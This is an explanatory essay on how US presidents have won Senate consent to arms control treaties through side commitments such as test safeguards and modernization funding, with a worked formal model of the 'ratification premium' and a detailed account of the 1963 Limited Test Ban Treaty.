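# Safeguards and modernization pledges as the price of Senate consent to arms treaties

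## What does Senate consent require, and what counts as a side commitment?

In American arms control, a side commitment is a promise that a president makes to win Senate votes for a treaty. It changes what the United States does outside the treaty, but not the treaty's limits or its verification, the inspections and data exchanges that let each party check the other. In 2010, for example, President Barack Obama sent the Senate the New START treaty, which limited the strategic nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy. On the same day, he gave Congress a classified plan to maintain and renew the American arsenal. According to the fact sheet *The New START Treaty* (2010), the plan included $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, the laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain warheads.

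New START did not require the spending in Obama's modernization plan. The treaty allowed each side to modernize the weapons it kept, and the plan committed the administration to doing so. Congress had required a plan by law, but the administration set the amounts. Presidents had made similar promises since at least 1963. A president who brought the Senate a treaty with China restraining advanced AI would need consent under the same rule, and might well look for something similar to offer.

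### The two-thirds rule

The Constitution lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present concur. In practice, the count covers senators present and voting, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. With all 100 senators voting, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 senators can block it. Absences lower both figures. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 with three senators absent, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), so the treaty needed 65 votes and 33 senators could have blocked it. The senator whose vote completes the two-thirds, called the pivotal senator, usually belongs to the opposition because neither party has held 67 seats in recent decades.

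The Senate consents to a treaty by approving a resolution of ratification, to which it can attach conditions, and the president then decides whether to ratify the treaty on those terms. A simple majority of senators can amend the resolution to include a promise, but two-thirds must approve the final text, and a promise that wins over some senators may drive others away. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) points to the risk that opponents of a test ban could insist on a package of promises so robust that the treaty's supporters would no longer think the treaty worth having.

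Opponents seldom need 34 votes to block a treaty, because the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on it. The treaty then stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next. The National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty* reports that the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21 as of 1999, but this count makes the president's position look stronger than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Foreign Relations Committee, found that in recent years the Senate had almost always preferred to leave an unwelcome treaty without a vote, which spares American negotiators a public defeat. A president therefore also needs the support of those who schedule the vote.

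### Treaties and their substitutes

Treaties account for less than 7 percent of the international agreements the United States has made since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). The rest are executive agreements, which bind the country in international law but do not go to the Senate for two-thirds consent. Congress authorizes most of them by ordinary legislation, and lawyers call these congressional-executive agreements. Others rest on a treaty that the Senate has already approved, or on the president's own constitutional powers.

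A political commitment creates no legal obligation. Presidents claim the authority to make one without asking Congress, though Congress has disputed the extent of that authority. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act required the president to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme to Congress for review, whether or not it was legally binding.

Under a special rule for arms control in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government may not use existing statutes to obligate the country to cut or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". To do that, the president needs either a treaty or a new act of Congress. The Senate would like to rule out the second option, and its New START resolution declared that further agreements of this kind may be made "only pursuant to the treaty-making power". But a declaration by one chamber does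 not repeal a statute, so the president can still legally seek either the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses.

The United States and the Soviet Union began to sign limits on strategic offensive weapons in the early 1970s, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2011) recounts; limits on nuclear testing came earlier. These are the agreements that matter for the history of side commitments:

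| Agreement | Signed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water; permits them underground |
| SALT I | 1972 | Restricts missile defences and freezes the number of strategic missile launchers |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Caps underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Applies the same cap to explosions for civil purposes |
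| SALT II | 1979 | Caps strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Bans all nuclear explosions |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Caps deployed strategic warheads |
| New START | 2010 | Caps deployed strategic warheads, and missile launchers and bombers whether deployed or not |

### Three ways to win a doubtful senator

The Senate can attach conditions to its consent by changing the treaty. It first did this in 1795 with the Jay Treaty, a commercial treaty with Britain. It consented on condition that the parties suspend part of an article on trade with the West Indies. If the Senate alters a treaty's text, the president must reopen negotiations with the other government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022). A reservation changes U.S. obligations under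 a treaty without changing its text, but the other party to a bilateral treaty must still accept it.

Administrations resist both, and the Senate usually defers to them. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, who voted against New START, complained in the Congressional Record that the Senate had accepted only two amendments by unanimous consent and that the others had failed or never come up. One concerned modernizing the weapons complex and the other continuing missile defence. Neither affected the limits on Russian or American forces.

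Stronger verification addresses a different worry, that the other side will cheat. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty went unratified for years, until the United States insisted on renegotiating their verification provisions. The Senate then consented by 98 to 0 in September 1990, sixteen years after the older treaty was signed. Stronger verification probably does not fully explain that margin, since the Cold War was ending and the Senate also attached a list of national safeguards to its consent.

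The remaining way is to promise something outside the treaty. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, made their support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty depend on four measures, which they called safeguards: vigorous underground testing, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of foreign nuclear activity. President John F. Kennedy gave the Senate's two party leaders written assurances on these points on 10 September, and the Senate consented two weeks later. Side commitments like these are attractive in practice because the United States can carry them out without Soviet agreement.

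A side commitment, unlike a verification provision, does not change the other party's obligations. The fourth safeguard of 1963 concerned the detection of cheating, but it counts as a side commitment because more money for American seismometers and intelligence analysts gave the Soviet Union no new duty. A new right to inspect Soviet test sites would have created such a duty and strengthened the treaty's verification. Understandings, in which the Senate records how it reads a treaty's terms, are not side commitments either. For example, the New START resolution includes an understanding that a missile launched from a railway car would count under the limits if Russia built one. This interprets the treaty without committing the United States to a new programme.

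### Who is bound, and for how long

The strength of a promise to senators depends on its legal form. The weakest form is a presidential statement, which politically commits the president who makes it. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced six safeguards as conditions of his own support for a comprehensive test ban. Four years later Senator Joseph Biden (1999), in *Amendment to the CTBT on the Advice and Consent of the Senate*, reminded his colleagues that Clinton could not bind future presidents with that announcement.

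A letter to Senate leaders, such as Kennedy's, has no greater legal force. But it is signed and addressed to named recipients, who can produce the text if the president backs away, and Kennedy's wording ("unqualified and unequivocal assurances") left him little room to do so. His successors had more room, and in January 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced the promised readiness to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" to a "basic capability", because underground testing had proved valuable and the old standard was expensive to maintain.

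The Senate can also put the promise in its resolution of ratification as a declaration, which expresses the Senate's opinion or intent and obliges nobody to act. The safeguards of 1990 took this form. They called for "effective and continuing underground nuclear test programs", on the condition that safeguards should be consistent with national interests and resources. In 1992, two years after the declaration, Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on all American nuclear tests, and President George H. W. Bush signed it.

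A binding condition goes further, because the Senate makes its consent depend on it and a president who ratifies the treaty accepts it. It takes effect only if the Senate consents and the president ratifies, and where it governs how the United States carries out the treaty, it has little left to govern once the treaty ends. Biden therefore overstated the reach of such conditions when he argued in 1999 that they bind all future presidents and would lock in the test-ban safeguards "for all time". A condition may also require less than a quick reading suggests. The New START resolution lists modernization among its binding conditions, but it required Obama to certify only that he "intends to" modernize or replace the missiles, submarines and bombers. The passage on funding the ten-year plan expresses only the "sense of the Senate", but the reporting requirement is binding. If Congress provides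 too little money, the president must explain within 60 days how he proposes to make up the shortfall and whether the treaty still serves the national interest.

A condition cannot appropriate money either. Biden told the Senate that his first condition, on stockpile stewardship (the programme that maintains warheads by experiment and computation, without nuclear explosions), would assure the programme's funding. In the same speech he admitted that the House of Representatives had already made difficulties over the sum. The House has no vote on a treaty and is not a party to the Senate's conditions. But the Congressional Research Service noted in its 2001 study that both houses have to pass any new law or funding a promise requires. A president who promises spending to win senators' votes therefore also needs the House's consent, which he may not have.

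A statute binds the executive branch under every later president until Congress changes the law. It can also cancel an earlier promise. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 1994 did both. One section set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program. The section before it barred the government from spending money on the capability to test in the atmosphere, which ended a safeguard that the Joint Chiefs had demanded in 1963 and the Senate had endorsed again in 1990. The conferees said the country no longer needed it.

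A statute may create a programme and still leave it short of funds. An appropriation is the strongest form of commitment in one respect, since it supplies money that a laboratory can spend, but Congress usually provides such money a year at a time. The $80 billion of 2010 was the sum of ten yearly projections, each of which would need its own vote. A senator who wants both a lasting commitment and money has to ask for several forms together, and even then depends on future Congresses that were not part of the bargain.

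### The Joint Chiefs of Staff

Most senators cannot judge for themselves whether an arms treaty leaves enough weapons, whether the other side could cheat unnoticed, or what it would gain by cheating. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) assumes that the president knows much more about these matters than most members of Congress do. Voters give senators little guidance. A Pew survey cited in the paper, taken just before the New START vote, found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

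The approval of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reassures a senator who distrusts the president's motives, because the Chiefs have the technical knowledge, testify before the committees, and would have to fight with whatever forces the treaty left them. It also gives the senator something to cite at home. The Obama administration used this in 2010 when it stressed that it had based the forces it planned to keep under New START on the Chiefs' recommendations.

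Kreps and colleagues conclude that the Chiefs' backing is necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. In 1999 the Chiefs' chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that they supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "with the safeguards package", but the Senate still rejected it, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. There is less evidence that their backing is necessary, because presidents take care to secure it before the vote, so there is little record of what happens without it. The president also helps choose the Chiefs, so their backing may carry less weight with a senator who suspects the president of appointing agreeable officers.

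Presidents may thus have to bargain twice, first with the Chiefs for their endorsement and then with senators who want more than that endorsement. The safeguards of 1963 began as the Chiefs' demands, and senators then wanted the president's assurance that he would meet them. Kreps and colleagues leave the Chiefs out of their formal model and focus on the second bargain, in which a president must make concessions for ratification beyond those needed for military support.

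## Why would a hawkish senator accept a promise outside the treaty?

In its 2009 report on a possible second vote on the test ban, the Congressional Research Service observed that debate "often does not change votes whereas bargaining often does". It said that the arguments in 1999 rarely if ever led either side to change its position. The 1999 vote, which was nearly along party lines, is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since the treaty came with safeguards and still lost. But senators can negotiate over the size of a promise, but not over whether Russia could hide a nuclear test.

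The report describes several kinds of undecided senators whom a promise might persuade. Some find the arguments evenly balanced and want a further reason to decide. Some want a stronger political case for their vote. Others think the treaty is worthwhile only if further measures make up for its risks. Still others expect the United States never to test again, with or without a treaty, so they lose little by ratifying it and can use the debate to obtain security measures they want anyway.

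The treaty's existing supporters must still be able to accept the promise. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this limit with three packages. Package A contains measures that most senators could agree on, such as continued stockpile stewardship and a steady supply of trained scientists. Package B contains measures that many of the treaty's supporters dislike but would accept to gain votes. Package C is so demanding that those supporters would rather have no treaty. If 66 senators already favour the treaty, the outcome depends on whether they can accept what the 67th demands.

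More money for American laboratories does not make the other side any more honest, so it is not obvious why it should satisfy a senator who fears cheating. In the formal model of ratification by Kreps and colleagues, a promise can compensate a well-informed hawk for a treaty that cuts somewhat too deeply, and other senators can judge from how much the hawk demands whether the treaty is safe.

### Why senators doubt a dove

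In the model, a hawk will give up more domestic consumption than a dove for a better position against a foreign rival. In American arms control, the split roughly follows party lines, with Republicans on the hawkish side.

A dovish president has trouble persuading senators to support a treaty because they know he favors arms cuts and they lack his information about the rival. They cannot tell whether he is proposing the treaty because the rival is trustworthy or because he would want one anyway. A hawkish president who proposes the same treaty is easier to believe because he would not give up weapons without good reason.

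Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that this advantage depends on the leader knowing more about foreign affairs than the people who hold him to account. If they know as much as he does, they can judge whether a deal is sound without relying on his reputation as a hawk. Goldfien applies the point to dictators who answer to experienced officials, but it also helps to explain the Senate. A few specialists there, often members of the Armed Services or Foreign Relations committees, can check the president's claims better than their colleagues can.

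In survey experiments reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with a foreign enemy. Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), by the same two political scientists, describes one of their experiments. In the spring of 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imagined president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China in the Arctic. The text randomly made him a hawk or a dove and, independently, a Democrat or a Republican. Half the participants read that he was withdrawing American troops and cancelling military exercises, and the other half read that he was keeping to existing policy.

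Withdrawal raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points when a dove ordered it and by 12 points when a hawk did. Participants were also more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk pursued it. The gap in disapproval is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is weak evidence about ratification because the participants were ordinary citizens judging a unilateral gesture rather than senators judging a treaty.

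### How the model works

The American actors in the model are the president, the pivotal senator and an endorser. The endorser is a senator with recognised defence expertise, whose support less informed colleagues take as a sign that a treaty is safe. The state of the world is either good, meaning the rival will comply with the treaty, or bad, meaning it will sign but keep its weapons. The president and the endorser know which state they are in, but the pivotal senator knows only how likely each one is.

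The president first proposes a treaty. The rival agrees if the American cuts are deep enough, and the treaty then goes to the Senate. The endorser decides whether to support it, and the pivotal senator sees this decision before voting. If the Senate consents, the United States makes its cuts in either state of the world, but the rival makes its cuts only in the good one. If the Senate refuses, both countries keep their existing forces and the president suffers politically.

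All three actors judge the outcome by the same formula:

U = (1 − m) + g·m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of US resources that goes to military effort, and f is the rival's share. The first term, 1 − m, is what remains for domestic consumption. The fraction m/(m + f) is the US portion of the two countries' combined effort, and it determines how much of a contested international good the United States gets. The weight g is the actor's hawkishness, meaning how much he or she values that good relative to consumption.

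In the supplement to their paper, Kreps and colleagues derive each actor's preferred level of effort, √(g·f) − f. Suppose both countries' effort stands at 0.25. An actor with a g of 1.0 prefers 0.25 for the United States, while an actor with a g of 0.4 prefers about 0.07. The second actor would cut American effort by nearly three-quarters even if the rival cut nothing.

A very dovish president would sign a treaty just as readily if he knew the rival would cheat, because the treaty gives him cover for cuts he wants anyway. The pivotal senator therefore learns nothing from his signature about whether the treaty is safe. A moderate or even mildly dovish president would refuse to make the cuts if he knew the rival would cheat, so the senator can infer from his signature that the treaty is safe, without needing anyone else to endorse it.

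Without side commitments, a dovish president can propose cuts so modest that the endorser will support them without asking for anything in return, and the Senate will certainly consent. He can also propose deeper cuts without an endorsement and risk defeat. The pivotal senator would accept the deeper cuts in the good state, but if she always approved them, the president would propose the same treaty in the bad state. She therefore has to reject it some of the time, so the Senate sometimes turns down safe treaties and sometimes accepts unsafe ones.

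### An illustration with numbers

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Both countries begin with a military effort of 0.25. A treaty would reduce the United States to 0.12 and the rival to 0.20, and the rival will not sign a treaty that cuts American effort by less. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.25 while American effort still falls to 0.12. The table shows each actor's value of U, with the change from no treaty in brackets.

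| Actor | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorser | 1.2 | 1.350 | 1.330 (−0.020) | 1.269 (−0.081) |
| Pivotal senator | 1.0 | 1.250 | 1.255 (+0.005) | 1.204 (−0.046) |
| President | 0.4 | 0.950 | 1.030 (+0.080) | 1.010 (+0.060) |

Without a treaty, the United States has half of the combined effort, so the pivotal senator's U is 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.25. If the rival complies, the American share falls to 0.12/0.32, or 0.375, and U is 0.88 + 0.375, or 1.255. If the rival cheats, the share falls to 0.12/0.37, or about 0.324, and U is about 1.204. The senator therefore gains only 0.005 if the rival complies and loses about nine times as much if it cheats. She would have to be about 90 percent sure of compliance to vote for the treaty on that basis alone.

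The endorser is worse off under the treaty whether the rival complies or cheats. Making up the loss would take about 0.02 if the rival complies and about 0.08 if it cheats. Suppose the president loses one unit for every unit he gives the endorser. If the rival complies, he gives up about 0.02 for a treaty worth about 0.08 to him. If the rival cheats, he would have to give up about 0.08 for a treaty worth about 0.06, so he does not compensate the endorser.

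By the same reasoning, the pivotal senator can infer that the treaty is safe when the endorser accepts only 0.02, because an endorser who knew that the rival would cheat would have held out for 0.08. The endorsement therefore informs her even though she knows that the president bought it.

The president's refusal to pay in the bad state depends on the numbers chosen here. A more dovish president, with a g of 0.2, would value even the broken treaty at about 0.095, so he would pay 0.08 for an endorsement. In the proof, Kreps and colleagues rely on the pivotal senator to stop him. She rejects any treaty that the endorser supports in return for the higher payment, because the size of the payment shows that the rival will cheat. The president foresees this and does not make the offer.

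The president could bargain with the pivotal senator directly, but would have to concede more. She lacks the endorser's information, so an offer reassures her only if it is larger than a president in the bad state would make. In the example, such a president would concede up to 0.06, three times what the endorser requires to support a safe treaty. The pivotal senator may also prefer to let a specialist bargain. She has little time to study missile limits, and a more hawkish colleague can restrain a dovish president who would otherwise push her to accept the deepest cuts she could tolerate.

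The example takes the treaty's terms as fixed. If the president could choose them, he would set American effort at about 0.136, the deepest cut that this endorser supports without a promise outside the treaty. He makes the promise only because the rival insists on 0.12. The president is also more dovish than the paper's proofs allow. Kreps and colleagues assume that everyone wants more American effort when the rival's effort rises, which requires g to be greater than 4f. When the two countries start out equal, no president who wants unilateral cuts can meet that condition. The comparison of payoffs in the table does not depend on this assumption.

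### Why the payment is usually defence effort

In principle, a president could offer the endorser anything he or she values, including a project in the endorser's home state. But the endorser has to argue publicly that the treaty is safe, and Kreps and colleagues note that a concession unrelated to defence would look unseemly and weaken that argument. An increase in military effort in areas the treaty does not restrict is easier to defend. It also brings the net cut in American strength closer to what the endorser would have accepted without a concession.

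The president loses less than one unit for each unit of military effort he promises, because he too places some value on military strength. If the rival complies in the example, the endorser needs American effort to rise from 0.12 to about 0.136, which makes the president worse off by only about 0.004. If the rival cheats, the endorser will accept only the original 0.25, which would undo the entire American cut and leave the president no better off than without a treaty. The endorser's demands therefore still distinguish a safe treaty from an unsafe one. This calculation assumes that spending outside the treaty adds as much strength as spending on the forces the treaty limits, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

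Kreps and colleagues call the concessions a dove must make to win ratification the ratification premium. They use it to revise the saying that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could go to China. They write that Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate in 1968, could also have gone if he had won, "but his ticket would have been more expensive". The premium also affects how much restraint a treaty produces. A dove who increases defence effort to win ratification may end up with more total military effort than a moderate dove who signs a treaty with smaller headline cuts.

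### Polarization and the price

The president has to promise more as the parties move apart. Polarization puts a Democratic president further from the pivotal senator, and it increases the political benefit an opposition senator gets from denying the president a success. To win that senator's endorsement, the president has to make up for the loss of this benefit as well as for the treaty's military disadvantages.

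In the example, a partisan benefit of 0.03 raises the price of a safe treaty from 0.02 to 0.05, which the president would still pay. A benefit of 0.07 raises it to 0.09, more than the treaty is worth to him, so the treaty fails even though the rival would have kept it. The pivotal senator gains only 0.005 from a safe treaty, so she would vote against it if the partisan benefit were any larger than that, unless the promised programmes were worth something to her too.

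Polarization also exposes more presidents to the credibility problem because, in the model, a president's dovishness depends partly on what the pivotal senator will accept. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to achieve smaller cuts and to have more reason to bypass the Senate, for instance through executive agreements.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The argument that a bought endorsement is informative holds only if other senators can see the payment, which is plausible for large defence programmes. The Obama administration published the $80 billion figure in 2010 even though the plan behind it was classified, and Kreps and colleagues report that the payments in their other cases were also visible.

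But senators also need to know what the endorser would have demanded in each state of the world. An endorser with a partisan benefit of 0.06 would demand 0.08 for a perfectly safe treaty, which is what a nonpartisan endorser demands for an unsafe one. A pivotal senator who misjudged the endorser's motives could reject a good treaty because the demand suggested it was unsafe. The model excludes this mistake by assuming that the actors know one another's preferences and that only the state of the world is hidden, whereas real senators have to guess at both.

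Kreps and colleagues also assume that the treaty and the promised programme take effect together or not at all. But a treaty can enter into force within months, while the programme depends on years of appropriations. The Congressional Research Service expected this to cause trouble in a new vote on the test ban. Opponents argued that the United States had not adequately carried out its existing safeguards, and a congressional commission had called recent funding for them inadequate. Supporters could reply that Congress had appropriated $68.9 billion for stockpile stewardship from fiscal year 1996 through 2008, on average slightly more than administrations had requested. Both sides could maintain their positions because the safeguards did not specify how the government should carry them out, so there was no agreed way to measure progress.

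An endorser who doubts that a president will deliver will ask for a larger promise. If the endorser expects only a quarter of a promised programme to arrive, they have to demand 0.08 to receive 0.02. A president who intends to deliver the full 0.08 would then gain nothing from the treaty. Past broken promises can therefore block a safe treaty even when the current president is sincere.

The rival's role in the model is even simpler. It accepts any treaty with deep enough American cuts and does not reconsider when the president promises new military programmes to win votes. A real rival might anticipate those programmes and refuse to sign, or insist on limits to military activity outside the treaty, which would leave the president with less to offer. Kreps and colleagues answer that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending increases that Presidents Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama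 offered. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Senate never voted on Carter's treaty, SALT II, so only Obama's tested whether Moscow would tolerate such increases after ratification.

If the rival bargained, the president could also win better terms by pointing to a hawkish legislature at home, an idea associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. The rival's concessions would then help satisfy the endorser. The president would probably still need side commitments, because the endorser cannot credibly promise to be content with the improved terms and can ask for more once the president has signed.

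An observer also cannot easily tell hawkishness from partisan hostility. In the example, an endorser with a g of 1.2 and a partisan benefit of 0.03 requires 0.05 to endorse a safe treaty, and so does a nonpartisan endorser with a g of 1.44. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives are hard to distinguish in practice. Mattes and Weeks could separate a president's party from his hawkishness because they assigned each at random, which is not possible with the Senate record. SALT II is a partial exception, since Carter's main bargaining partner, Senator Sam Nunn, was a fellow Democrat and had no obvious partisan reason to want him to fail.

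A senator's motive matters to a president deciding what to offer. Senators who worry about American strength have a reason to accept more military effort as compensation. But a senator who mainly wants the president to fail may like the same programmes, yet can seek them through the ordinary defence budget and still vote against the treaty.

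## What was promised to pass the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear explosions legal, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff could ask for vigorous testing in return for supporting it. Negotiators had exempted underground tests to get around a dispute over inspections, and the exemption gave President Kennedy something to offer the Senate.

### How the treaty avoided inspections

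The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. That summer, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify such a ban, and recommended an organisation that could also carry out inspections. But the talks soon stalled (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The United States insisted on inspections, while the Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would be spies and wanted to settle the treaty before discussing verification.

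Governments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere without sending inspectors, so in September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and refused. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept two or three inspections under a complete ban, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew that offer and accepted a limited ban. The negotiators in Moscow finished a text in ten days.

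The treaty bans an underground explosion only if radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the country that sets it off. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy said it prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

The limited ban allowed underground tests, so Kennedy could promise vigorous testing without breaking the treaty, which would have been impossible under a complete ban. He began to make that promise in the same message, on 8 August, three days after the three governments signed. He told the Senate that the weapons laboratories would keep an active development programme that included underground tests, and that the country would be ready to test in the atmosphere again if necessary.

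Moscow had little ground to complain, because it claimed the same freedom. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, quoted the Soviet Union's reply to Chinese criticism of the treaty, in which it denied that the treaty would stop it from testing underground or enlarging its nuclear stockpile. His remarks appear in a Senate transcript in the CIA's files, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

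### The Chiefs' four safeguards

The Chiefs feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and lead the United States to drop its guard, according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty allowed the United States to keep testing, building and monitoring, but a relaxed public and a thrifty Congress might stop paying for this work. Because the fear was about American rather than Soviet behaviour, a president could address it with promises about his own government's conduct.

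The evidence for euphoria was mixed. One senator, who reluctantly expected to vote for the treaty, told his colleagues on 6 September that, judging by his mail and that of most members, people believed the danger of nuclear war had gone and world disarmament was near. His speech is recorded in another Senate transcript, the CIA's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications* (1963). But Senator Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader, had petitions against the treaty with 10,000 names, and he found mostly anxiety in his own mail.

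The first safeguard required "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons in every area of military importance. It addressed the fear of falling behind in weapons design. The promise to test underground also had to include funding, because nobody knew in 1963 how much the laboratories could learn from underground tests, and Kennedy conceded that atmospheric tests were a cheaper and quicker way to develop weapons.

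The safeguard went beyond what Kennedy's own case for the treaty required. He told the Senate that, according to a government report for the National Security Council, neither side's tests since 1959 had substantially changed the strategic balance. If so, the United States could have tested somewhat less without much danger, but the Joint Chiefs did not want to rely on that reasoning.

The Chiefs demanded modern laboratories and research programmes that would attract and keep scientists, because they feared that able people would leave if the work became dull or uncertain. Kennedy had himself warned earlier that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing an experiment that may never take place, according to a letter to him dated 24 September 1963 and printed in the CIA's *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

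Fulbright had some evidence that this fear was exaggerated. Between late 1958 and September 1961, the two superpowers had suspended testing without a treaty. According to the transcript of his remarks, American laboratories added staff during that period, and the United States tested underground only two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The United States took much longer to resume atmospheric testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after long preparations, and the United States did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. Political caution may explain part of the delay, but the Soviet Union might gain a similar lead by preparing secretly and then breaking the new treaty. The third safeguard addressed this risk by requiring the facilities and resources to start atmospheric tests "promptly" if national security demanded them or if Moscow abrogated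 any of the treaty's terms.

As the fourth safeguard, the Chiefs wanted better means of detecting violations, "within feasible and practical limits". They also wanted the United States to keep up its knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity, whether or not that activity broke the treaty. China had not signed the treaty and did not test its first weapon until October 1964.

### The doubts of the Stennis subcommittee

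The administration sent its most senior officials to argue for the treaty at the August hearings. Time listed Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Joint Chiefs chairman General Maxwell Taylor, and the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. Fulbright said that every witness before his committee except the physicist Edward Teller thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks.

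Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, heard a less favourable account. He chaired the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee, which had been studying test bans since September 1962. On 28 May 1963, before the Moscow negotiations began, he had asked the Senate to consider whether the country needed atmospheric tests to build a defence against Soviet missiles, to make sure that American warheads could get through a Soviet one, and to make sure that American missiles would survive a surprise nuclear attack.

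In August General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, testified in closed session that the treaty was not in the country's interest. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had no warning that he would appear. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reported that Power was less confident than others that the United States "could or would" keep its nuclear superiority under the treaty. The safeguards were better suited to the doubt about whether it would, because a president can promise to use the country's legal freedom to test but not that underground tests will answer every question.

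On 6 September Stennis announced he would vote against the treaty. A few days later his subcommittee distributed a 25-page report that found "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages". Six of its seven members supported the report, according to Time's *The Congress*. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat on the subcommittee, still voted for the treaty.

The safeguards could not easily have satisfied Stennis. If the United States needed atmospheric tests to answer his three questions, more underground tests would be a poor substitute, and being ready to resume atmospheric testing would help only after the treaty had broken down.

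Most senators were not in a position to check his judgment. The hearings from May to August, later published as the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Military aspects and implications of nuclear test ban proposals and related matters*, fill 996 pages. Stennis told the Senate that his staff could not remove the secret passages and print the rest before the debate ended. Senators could read the classified transcripts in the subcommittee's office, but those who did not had to rely on colleagues, the Chiefs or the president.

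### Dirksen's request

In a speech on 11 September, Dirksen described how he reached his decision (Congressional Record, 1963). He had attended hearings, talked at length with Teller and read a list of agreements the Soviets had broken. Wherever he went, people asked whether the United States was ready to test and what the government would do if Moscow cheated. Constituents telephoned at all hours, and one man from Florida scolded him at two in the morning.

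Dirksen drafted a resolution for both houses of Congress to calm fears about the treaty, but decided not to submit it. He then told Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader, that only the president could settle the matter. Cabinet officers and generals had already given assurances to the committees, but Dirksen called these officials "the second echelon in Government", and a president might disagree with them.

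The two leaders met with Kennedy for 45 minutes on Monday 9 September. Dirksen stressed to the Senate that the idea had come from them, not the White House. He had especially insisted that the United States be able to resume atmospheric tests at once if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Dirksen received Kennedy's reply by hand at 6:30 the next evening and read it to the Senate.

In the letter, Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, the president gave eight assurances. Four of them cover the same ground as the Chiefs' safeguards, but the wording differs:

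| Subject | The Chiefs' condition | Kennedy's assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programmes | A vigorous programme with the necessary staff and funds, until a more comprehensive treaty becomes possible |
| Laboratories | Modern facilities and research that attract and keep scientists | Strong laboratories and vigorous weapons development, with strategic forces able to retaliate after a surprise attack |
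| Atmospheric tests | Facilities and resources to begin "promptly" | "A posture of readiness", and the right to resume "forthwith" after a Soviet violation |
| Monitoring | Better detection, and continued knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Better detection of violations, "as required" |

Kennedy went further than the Chiefs on some points, mentioning funds for underground testing and adding a pledge about strategic forces. But he also kept some flexibility by promising underground tests only until there was a wider ban, which he told the senators he hoped for one day. He did not say how many tests there would be or how quickly the country could resume testing in the atmosphere. He gave the assurances "in confidence" that Congress, which would have to fund the policies, would support them.

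The other four assurances dealt with politics and law more than with weapons. Former President Dwight Eisenhower had written to Fulbright in August asking for what he called a reservation, to make clear that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Dirksen worried that a formal reservation could raise difficulties with the other signatories. He learned through an assistant that Eisenhower wanted a firm assurance, whatever its form. Kennedy gave one without conceding anything, since it restated the government's existing reading of the treaty.

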